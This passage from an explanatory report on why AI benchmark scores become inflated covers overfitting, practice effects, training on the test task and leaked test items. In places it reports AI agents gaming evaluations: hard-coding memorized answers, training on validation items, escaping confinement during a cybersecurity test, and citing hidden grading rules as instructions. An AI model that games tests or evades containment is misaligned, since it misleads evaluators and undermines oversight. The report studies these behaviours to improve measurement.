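Under these rules, the agents reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Choosing the final version on the unused 10% was hardly better than choosing it on the 10% that had guided the search. If the agents had overfitted to the search items, choosing on the unused items should have been clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code, and that the agents had not memorized the data. They do not rule out true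 overfitting in agents with more computing power.

The two diagnoses are similar, because picking a candidate for its lucky split is also selection on noise and inflates the winning score in the same way as picking the luckiest prompt. When each candidate has its own split, some can get easier items than others. A fixed split gives all candidates the same items, so much of the luck cancels out when the search program compares them. The experiment shows that this kind of inflation is avoidable, but the new rules changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fixed split and how much from hiding the labels or preventing faulty self-reports.

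Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found even less overfitting under controlled access. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds and received a numerical score each time, but could not see the validation items. On all eight datasets, validation performance stayed close to performance on another set that the agents could never access.

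The researchers also tried a variant of the Ladder in which the agent learned only whether a new model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. A run was limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements, so about 24 bits can record when the improvements happened. With so little feedback, the counting argument gives a useful guarantee, with margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points.

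Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to the simplicity of successful strategies. To test this, they had a language model summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words). They then gave the summary and the training data, but no validation data, to a new agent. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent matched the original's performance to within 5%. Such a short summary can't describe the quirks of thousands of validation items, so the strategy probably didn't depend on them.

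The results were very different when agents could open the validation data and had instructions to maximize the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, changes that reward memorization. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation items. Fresh agents could not reproduce these gains from a short summary. Testing for this caught all 38 inflated results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

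Some agents overfit even without access to the answer file. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents worked on recordings of Quran recitation with a score they could see but not alter. One agent wrote memorized answers into its program in all three of its runs, and the other never did. Six runs are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a test that is safe with one agent can be useless with another.

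### Rankings and levels

Hardt's group tested his view that model rankings carry over to other data even where accuracy figures do not. They used ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They selected its images from a noisy web crawl by comparing captions with the class, without the careful human checking that ImageNet had. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular image models ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount.

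Recht and colleagues' results mostly support this position, but it holds less well for models with similar scores. On the new ImageNet test, the former leader came third and the model that had been fourth came first. The two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test. Roelofs and colleagues similarly note that chance alone can reshuffle a Kaggle leaderboard if many competitors have nearly equal scores.

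Rankings of agents look less settled than rankings of image classifiers. On MLE-bench-30, the strongest version of AIRA2 beat CobraAgent on average leaderboard position after 24 hours, 81.5 to 72.7, but CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of its runs, compared with 72.2% for AIRA2. Toledo and colleagues found that the order of their own agents changed with the time allowed. Leaked test items can also reverse a ranking by giving some models an unfair advantage.

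A ranking is enough when someone has to pick one of several options. The airline can use it to choose between two agents at the same price, and researchers can use it to decide whether to keep a new training method. If one agent costs twice as much as the other, the airline also needs to know the size of the gap, which is less stable than the ranking. The same lead grew by about 70% between the two versions of CIFAR-10.

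The absolute score matters for other decisions, such as whether a system may act without human review, whether it has crossed a safety threshold and whether it performs better than people. A modest drop in accuracy can greatly increase the number of errors. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points on the new images, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If the airline receives 10,000 requests a day and its chosen agent scores 85%, it might plan for 1,500 failures a day. If the agent's accuracy were 11 points lower in use, as on ImageNet, its staff would have to handle 2,600, even if the agent were still the best one available.

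## What are practice effects, and when do they inflate a result?

A score can be too high even if the developers have never seen a test item or received a score from the test. A system trained on thousands of similar problems may do well because it is used to that kind of test, and its score then overstates the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, partly because job applicants often take a selection test more than once.

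### Retest gains in people

Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, define retest effects as the gains in score that people make when they take the same test, or a similar one, again. The usual measure is

d = (mean second score − mean first score) / SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing by it puts tests with different scales on a common footing.

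*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an adjusted average gain of 0.26 standard deviations when people retook a test. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, this is about 4 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of this size would move a person from the median to the 60th percentile of first-time takers.

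A gain of this size matters more near a cut-off. Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores at least one standard deviation above the first-time average. About 16% of first-time takers would pass. If everyone retook the test and gained 0.26 standard deviations, 23% would pass.

*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 122 studies and up to four rounds of testing. Scores rose at first, but not after the third test. This fits an earlier field study of 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs, *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002). Candidates who retook identical tests improved significantly from the first attempt to the second, and again from the second to the third.

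People may score higher on a second test because they remember particular questions, or because they have learned how to approach that kind of question and which strategies work best. They may also be less nervous, or they may really have become better at reasoning. The 2007 meta-analysis found larger gains when the second test was identical to the first, as one would expect if people remember questions. Gains were also larger when people had received coaching.

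Not all of these causes make the second score misleading. If nerves held down the first score, the second is more accurate, and if a person's reasoning has improved, the score should rise. Hausknecht and colleagues call the whole gain a practice effect. In the narrower sense that matters for inflated scores, a practice effect is only the part of the gain that comes from familiarity with the test rather than from improved ability.

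### How an AI system gets practice

A language model's internal numbers do not change when it takes a test. If testers run the same model twice on the same items and keep nothing from the first run, the two scores will differ only by chance. But an AI system can get practice in other ways:

- **Training on similar items.** Developers who know that a benchmark consists of school mathematics problems can collect or generate thousands more of them. This resembles coaching.
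- **Tuning to an answer format.** A model can learn to reply with a single letter, or to put its final number where the grader looks for it.
- **Memory carried from one item to the next.** An agent may keep notes during a test and use them on later items.
- **Repeated attempts with feedback.** An agent may see why its first attempt failed and try again.

An unfamiliar format can lower a model's score, much as nerves can lower a person's, because a model that knows the answer may write it in a form the grader cannot read. Some practice with the format makes the score a more accurate measure of the model's ability.

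Psychologists who study retesting can compare a first score with a second. Outside testers of an AI system seldom have a score from before the practice, because most of it took place during training, so they have to work out what the system would have scored without it. They also have to separate the effect of practice from two other sources of inflation: developers choosing among variants by their test scores, and test items leaking into the training data.

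### Agents that keep notes

Suppose the airline's agent keeps a notes file from one request to the next. On the twelfth test item, it discovers that the booking database lists all departure times in London time. It writes this down and stops misreading them. The agent's chance of passing an item now depends on how many items came before it.

Say the agent passes 70% of the first 50 items, 78% of the next 50, and 82% of the last 100. Its overall pass rate is 78%. If the testers had erased the notes after every item, it would have scored about 70%. If they had added another 200 items and the agent had stayed at 82%, it would have scored 80% overall.

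The right figure depends on how the airline will use the agent. If it erases the notes after each customer, for example to protect privacy, it should expect 70%. If it keeps the notes for months, 82% is the better estimate. The 78% average depends partly on the length of the test, so testers should also report the pass rate by position in the test.

The order of the items matters too. An agent that gets the hardest items last, when its notes are fullest, may score higher than one that gets them first. Agents being compared should get the items in the same order, and testers should repeat the test in several random orders, starting each time with an empty notes file. Testers also need these repeats to estimate the margin of error, because one mistaken note can cause errors on every later item that depends on it.

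After the test, the agent's notes contain information about the test items. If the agent keeps the notes and takes the test again, the items are no longer held out, and the second run is like a person's retest on the same form.

Earlier work can also make later tasks harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks on real Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and tests, once starting from code that included the human developers' earlier changes and once from code that included the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When success also required all the earlier tests to pass, the gap was 14 points.

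These agents inherited code, but the same design would work for notes. A tester can run each item twice, once with an empty notes file and once with the notes from earlier items. The difference in pass rates measures the carry-over.

If the agent receives a pass or fail result after each item, it can learn what the grader accepts as well as how to help customers. Second attempts raise a similar problem. A coding test may reasonably allow them, because a programmer can often run a program, read the error message and try again. But the airline's customers do not supply a grader's verdict, so the airline needs the pass rate on first attempts.

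### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) provide the most direct evidence on practice in language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, short of training on the test items. For example, developers may add questions and answers to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

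They tested 56 base models, which have been trained on general text but not tuned as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. The researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then.

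Newer models often train on more data, so the comparison had to allow for the amount of computation. The researchers estimated this as C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

in which

- A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing;
- c is the level of log C at which models begin to do better than guessing;
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C;
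- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.

On average, newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that used the same amount of computation.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, in three passes. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The MMLU practice came to about 90 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the training of a model already trained on a trillion. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant on either test. The older models had gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already received much of it.

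In a second experiment, using only older models, the researchers gave practice to a copy of each model and compared it with the original. The resulting gap was much like the one between newer and older models, and it disappeared after both groups received further practice.

A third experiment helps show what kind of practice was involved. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also have four possible answers per question. But the standard procedure checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, so the model doesn't have to pick a letter from a list. Newer models had no apparent advantage with this procedure, but they did when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If newer models had just memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats. Much of their lead on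 multiple-choice tests was therefore probably a practice effect in the narrow sense.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the expected form of answer. The experiment shows that older models could catch up through practice, but not that the newer models' lead was an illusion.

Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings on both tests. Rankings of image classifiers carried over well to new data, but those classifiers had all trained on the same images. Language models differ widely in how much practice they have had for a given test, so their ranking on it can partly reflect that practice.

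### Giving every system the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose making this adjustment routine. Before comparing models, testers would train each one on the same task-relevant data, using enough that any earlier practice makes little further difference. The airline could similarly give agents from two suppliers the same 800 development items and the same time to tune before it runs the 200 test items.

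The proposal has practical limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Testers have to pay for the extra training, and for many tasks they will not find enough suitable data. If one developer has a large private collection of practice problems, nobody else can match it. Testers also need permission to train the model, which they may not have if a company sells access only to the model's outputs.

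Equal practice also changes what a test measures. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method is better than an old one. A customer who will use a model exactly as delivered should test it that way, because the practice it has already had is part of the product.

### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

Testers who cannot retrain a model can change the test instead. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, does this with 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, describes DeepSWE as 113 software engineering tasks that the benchmark's makers wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects. MaxxBench changes the tasks' requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests. An agent that has learned habits from the original tasks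 may follow them even where the new instructions differ.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two agents on the original and altered versions of the 89 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers take these drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to familiar tasks.

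The two falls are unlikely to be due to chance, although 89 tasks is a small number. If we treat each task as a single attempt and the two versions as independent tests, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0 to 27 points for DeepSeek and from about 3 to 28 for Kimi. These intervals overstate the uncertainty, because the versions share their underlying tasks and the agents attempted each task four times in the original version and twice in the altered one.

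More seriously, the altered tasks may be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, even if it has never seen the original. Rewriting can also produce faulty tasks, in which the tests reject correct solutions. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used language models to turn coding problems into harder ones. The average share of rewritten problems that were valid ranged from 79% to 98%, depending on the procedure and the rewriting model.

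Relatively few faulty tasks could explain the MaxxBench result. Suppose 16 of the 89 altered tasks were impossible to pass and the other 73 were exactly as hard as before. DeepSeek's expected score would fall from 75.8% to about 62%, and Kimi's from 83.8% to about 69%, very close to what Qin and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that MaxxBench has this many faulty tasks, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone.

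To separate familiarity from difficulty, testers need a comparison with someone who does not know the original tasks:

practice effect ≈ fall for the familiar agent − fall for the unfamiliar agent.

If the score of a similarly strong agent unfamiliar with the tasks fell by 5 points, for example, practice could account for only about 8 of the 13 points DeepSeek lost. Such an agent may be hard to find. A model from before DeepSWE's release cannot have been trained on the tasks, but it will probably be weaker, and the same added difficulty may lower the scores of weak and strong models by different amounts. Testers could instead recruit programmers who have seen neither version and randomly assign each one a version.

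The cleanest control for practice effects has to start before a benchmark is published. Its makers could write two versions of every task, publish one at random, and keep the other secret. Across many tasks, the published and secret versions would be about equally hard, so if later models did clearly better on the published ones, the likely reason would be familiarity or leakage.

Without a control of this kind, even a large fall is difficult to read. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on an old and a new version of the company's coding benchmark:

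| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder. The tasks' reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so all six models should score lower. Scores fell very unevenly, but a harder test can also spread out models that scored close together on an easier one, as the new CIFAR-10 images did. SWE-2 dropped from third place to last, while the other models kept their order. Either practice on the older kind of task or a particular weakness in large changes could explain this.

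Testers also cannot assume that two tests are comparable because they have the same label. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that SWE-bench and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mostly of tasks in which an agent resolves a reported issue, but that they differ on all three of the study's measures of code changes.

### Is practice just learning?

One can object that practice effects are simply learning. People get better at mathematics by solving problems, and nobody calls a student's exam result inflated because the student did the exercises. A language model gets all its abilities from training on examples, so it makes little sense to ask what it could do without practice.

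The objection is right when the gain carries over to new items of equal difficulty. Suppose the airline trains its agent on 5,000 practice requests, and its score on a familiar test rises from 70% to 85%. The untrained agent also scored 70% on a set of new requests. If the trained agent scores 85% on these too, the whole gain is learning. If it scores 80%, 10 points are learning and 5 are a practice effect. The two sets must also be equally hard for the trained agent. If the new requests are harder for it, real learning will look like a practice effect.

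The new items also have to represent the cases the airline wants to make a claim about. Suppose the staff who write its test items always put the booking number in the first line, and the agent has learned to look there. This habit will help on new items from the same staff, however many they write, but not with real customers, who may put the number at the end or leave it out. To detect the problem, the airline needs new items from a different source, such as actual customer messages.

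A gain from practice can be genuine for one claim and inflated for another. Skill at choosing among lettered options helps a model on every new multiple-choice test. But a higher score that comes from this skill is misleading evidence that the model knows more than another, because its lead can disappear when the same questions are asked in a different format.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test of this kind for coding models. Because 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from the web framework Django, the researchers built three new sets of tasks from Django's code: writing a method, completing one, and repairing a fault. They reason that if tuning for SWE-bench improves general skill with a large code base, the tuned models should also do better on these related tasks.

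Success on such a test would be good evidence of learning, but failure would be ambiguous. SWE-bench agents typically search files and run programs, while the Django tests give the model tasks directly, without an agent's tools. A model could therefore have become much better at using tools without improving on the Django tests. A fair transfer test has to change only what is incidental to the claimed ability.

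### Practice in human baselines

Many AI results include a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test. This score depends on practice too. Suppose people average 70% on their first attempt at an unfamiliar test, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An AI system that scores 72% beats the average person. But if people gain 0.26 standard deviations on a second attempt, as they do on ability tests, their average rises to 72.6%, and the system is slightly behind.

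Practice can also build up within a baseline study when the same few people work through all the items, just as it does for an agent that keeps notes. Testers can address this by giving each person the items in a different random order, or by recruiting enough people that nobody does more than a few.

How much practice people should have depends on the claim. If developers say that a system can handle a new kind of problem as well as people can, both should be seeing it for the first time. It is easy to find people who haven't seen the problem, but hard to establish that a model trained on much of the web hasn't. If the claim is that a system can do a job, the baseline should come from people who already do that job. The finding that retest gains stop after the third test suggests that two practice rounds may be enough for short reasoning tests, but people may keep improving for much longer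 at work that takes hours or days. The airline should compare its tuned agent with staff who have spent months at the service desk, since the agent would take over their work.

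## What happens when the test items themselves leak?

A model trained on the test items can score well by recalling the answers. Unlike a skill, a memorized answer helps only on its own item. How much this inflates the score depends on how often the items appeared in training, how large the model is and what it was trained on afterwards. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they usually have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour.

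### How test items reach a model

Test items most commonly leak into training data through copies on the web. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French-English language models, describes an educational website that carries a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site's text went into the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers publish their data. Of all MMLU questions, 24% appear word for word in that data, compared with 1% for the first version of OLMo.

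Data filters may explain part of the increase. Developers often use a small classifier to select high-quality web pages. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 web documents and had four such classifiers rank them all. The classifier used for OLMo 2's data placed every hidden item from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would therefore keep all of these items and raise their share of the training data about twentyfold. This can happen unintentionally, because a filter that favours short questions with clear answers also favours exam questions.

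An item can also leak through the text it came from. Many HellaSwag items are passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and if a model's training data includes those pages, it also includes the correct endings.

Other routes are harder to trace. Someone may paraphrase or translate a test question for a study guide, and a search for the original wording will miss it. Developers also train models on text written by other models. If a model that has memorized a test generates practice problems, some of them may be test items, and another developer could train on them without downloading the test.

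Logs of earlier tests carry the same risk. If the airline runs its 200 items through a supplier's hosted model, the supplier receives every request and might later train on it. If another hosted model grades the answers, its logs will also contain the marking scheme.

An agent with internet access may find the answers during the test. Chivers reports for the news site Semafor that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

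### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) leaked a test set on purpose to measure the effect. They trained small language models from scratch, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters, with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set mixed into the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and the model has to write out a solution to each.

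With 10 or fewer copies of the test items in the training data, models scored close to those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its 6.9 billion training tokens. The same number of copies also raised scores more for larger models.

The gains came from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, whether or not it had seen the originals. But models this small cannot do competition mathematics anyway, so the experiment does not show whether a more capable model could learn something useful from leaked solutions.

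A leak was detectable long before it raised the score. The researchers measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the more probable the model finds their text. They described how loss falls with computation C by the formula

L(C) = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where C₀ and α are fitted constants and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, E was about 3.59. Almost every model that had trained on even a single copy had a lower loss than this. If the formula holds, no amount of extra computation on clean text could have matched the effect of one copy. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and dose.

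Later training can reduce the effect of a leak. The researchers trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. This lowered the clean models' loss on MATH but raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones, since the copies now made up a smaller share of their training data. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, training them further on MATH's separate training problems. Loss on the test set fell for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies and rose for those trained on more. The contaminated models were forgetting the memorized solutions, although most improved on problems with changed numbers.

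Randomness in the output also weakens recall, especially for long answers. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of writing each token as it memorized it, and a single error ruins the solution. It will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A leaked multiple-choice item is much easier to exploit, because the model needs to recall only one letter.

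These thresholds do not transfer directly to commercial models. A model with hundreds of times more parameters may memorize a text after fewer copies, but it is also trained on far more other text, which dilutes those copies.

### When training on a test raises other scores

Godey and colleagues also trained deliberately on test sets, but with larger models and only in the last stage of training. They continued training a model with 8 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens, mixing benchmark test items with ordinary data. Its average over a set of English and French tests rose from 57.0% to 65.2%. That is still far from perfect, and the researchers suggest that the ordinary data prevented complete memorization. When test items made up more than 75% of the mix, the model did memorize them, but its scores collapsed if the wording of the prompt changed slightly.

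They also tested the model on four benchmarks left out of the mix. On CareQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 56.3% when test items made up 16% of the mix. On the other three, the largest gain was 3.5 points, and no score fell by more than a point.

The CareQA gain cannot come from memorized CareQA items if the training data contained none. The model may have learned medical facts from leaked questions on related subjects, which would be real learning, or it may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which would be a practice effect. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

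This complicates the study of leaks in two ways. First, a good score on a new test doesn't prove a model is free of contamination, because training on old tests may have raised that score as well. Second, a leaked item can teach a model something it can use elsewhere, so not everything the model gained from the leak is worthless.

### Base models that recite test sets

The strongest evidence of leaks in recently released models comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tests four base models on 20 benchmarks. Base models continue whatever text they receive, and the researchers used this in a continuation probe:

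1. Give the model a few solved examples, followed by one test question.
2. Switch off the signals that normally end an answer, so that the model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.
3. Compare the questions it writes after its answer with the other items in the same test set, ignoring any item that was already in the prompt.

One of the models was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave it problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. It answered the problem and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. It also reproduced a typing error, "examble", from the original. In one output on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote completely matched the originals.

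The matching rule counts an item as leaked only if the model writes the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but allows no paraphrase. For a programming task, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works equally well doesn't count.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
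|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU items leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
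| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

Such matches are very hard to explain without exposure to the test. Judging by the order of the items, ERNIE probably trained on copies of whole test sets or long stretches of them, since a web page that quotes a few questions would seldom keep them in the test file's order.

The probe can't show how those copies got there or whether anyone put them there deliberately. According to *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu trained the model on 33.5 trillion tokens. The web portion went through model-driven quality filtering, according to *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, a launch report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some filters of that kind favour test items, as the experiment with 35 hidden items showed, so an accidental leak is possible. Baidu also compared ERNIE with the same three rivals on 30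 benchmarks, according to the same report, so any inflation is relevant to the company's own case for the model.

### Correcting a score for leaked items

The last row of the table gives what the researchers call the Anti-Hack score:

adjusted score = (items answered correctly and not leaked) / (all items).

With this correction, ERNIE falls from first place to last and Hy3 moves into first. MiMo drops from second to third, mostly because of HumanEval.

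The correction may overshoot, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. If 80% of a test has leaked, the adjusted score cannot exceed 20%, however capable the model is. One can get a rough idea of the problem by dividing the adjusted score by the share of items that did not leak, which gives the model's accuracy on those items alone. For ERNIE, the study's figures imply the following:

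| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE did almost as well on the items it had not recited. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did much worse on those items, scoring 50%. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full GPQA set, so ERNIE may be about equal to them, even though its original score was 8 points above the best of theirs and its adjusted score is at least 14 points below all of them.

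This check can miss leaked items. ERNIE may have trained on items it did not recite, which would inflate its accuracy on those too. The leaked items may also be easier than the rest. Item-level results from the other models would help test this. If models that did not recite the GPQA items also scored much higher on the same third of the test, difficulty would explain part of the gap.

The averages also include a correction that the researchers say is not justified. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. For example, one sentence is about which of two surgeons got the easier cases, and its twin is about which got the harder ones. A model given one sentence can produce the other without having been trained on it, and all four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of the set. Marking these items wrong accounts for about half a point of each model's loss.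 That is more than a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

The correction can also be too small, because the matching misses paraphrases, translations and partly remembered items. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the exact HumanEval+ solution. The strict rule, which requires both, therefore lowers ERNIE's score on this benchmark only from 84.8% to 78.7%. When the researchers counted an item as leaked if the model reproduced just the question, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell to 60.93.

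Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, make this point about a different kind of correction, which changes how a contaminated model generates text in order to suppress memorized answers. Researchers usually judge such methods by comparing the corrected model's average with that of a clean model. But if the correction leaves the chance of success 20 points too low on half of the items and 20 points too high on the other half, the averages will match even though every item is wrong. Hou and colleagues instead average the absolute differences between the two models' chances of success on each item, which would give 20 points in this case. Outside an experiment, there is usually no clean version of the model to compare with.

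### An agent that knew the hidden rules

In agent tests, the secret part is often the grading rule. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to carry out on a computer and then runs hidden tests on the result. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on this benchmark in a technical report for R40 Research, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarizes their results. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated, as if they were part of its instructions, grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests. The earlier Kimi K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule.

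*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task in that benchmark is to write a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and the task description doesn't mention vocal ranges. The researchers wrote the opening words of K3.1 Pro's reasoning so that the model would go on to list its instructions, and its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

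| Tasks where the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task normally | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

Some of these cases may be good guesses, since vocal ranges appear in harmony textbooks. The automatic judge that produced the counts may also record matches where there are none. The older model shows roughly how often this happens, since it should be able to make many of the same guesses. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning K3 with further training. The large difference between the two therefore suggests that the rules entered during this later training.

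K3.1 Pro's behaviour on another task is harder to attribute to guessing. While working on a problem about food measurements, it considered an extra correction step and had a physical reason to take it, but rejected the step on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such instruction, and the resulting answer fell inside the range that the hidden test accepts. The counts in the table do not show how many tasks K3.1 Pro passed only through knowledge of a rule.

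### Detection methods and their errors

Searching the training data for test items is the most direct method, but it requires access to that data. It also makes mistakes. Godey and colleagues found that their search missed web copies with different formatting and produced false matches for generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

A match doesn't prove that the leak raised the score, either. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others. But Mistral-7B, from a different developer, had a similar gap of 5.4 points between the same two sets of questions. The matched questions may have been in both models' data, or they may be easier. The evidence from HellaSwag is slightly clearer. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on WikiHow items with an exact match in its data than on WikiHow items as a whole, while the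 difference for other models was mostly 2 to 3 points.

Testers without the training data can look for unusually low loss on the test items, if they have access to the model's probabilities. This method is sensitive, since even one copy of the MATH benchmark in the training data noticeably lowered the loss of small models. But a model may also find a text probable because it is simple or formulaic, and later training can raise the loss again.

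Completion tests give the model the first half of a question and check whether it can supply the second half, but the first half may make the rest easy to guess. The continuation probe avoids this problem because its prompt contains no part of the target item, although the WinoGrande twins show that related items can still cause false alarms. Failure to recite an item proves little, because a model can benefit from an item it cannot reproduce exactly.

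Hou and colleagues describe another sign of memorization. When they sampled many answers from a contaminated model, its answers to leaked questions clustered around the most probable answer, while its answers to other questions varied widely. A model might also answer an easy question in much the same words every time, so consistency alone is weak evidence of memorization.

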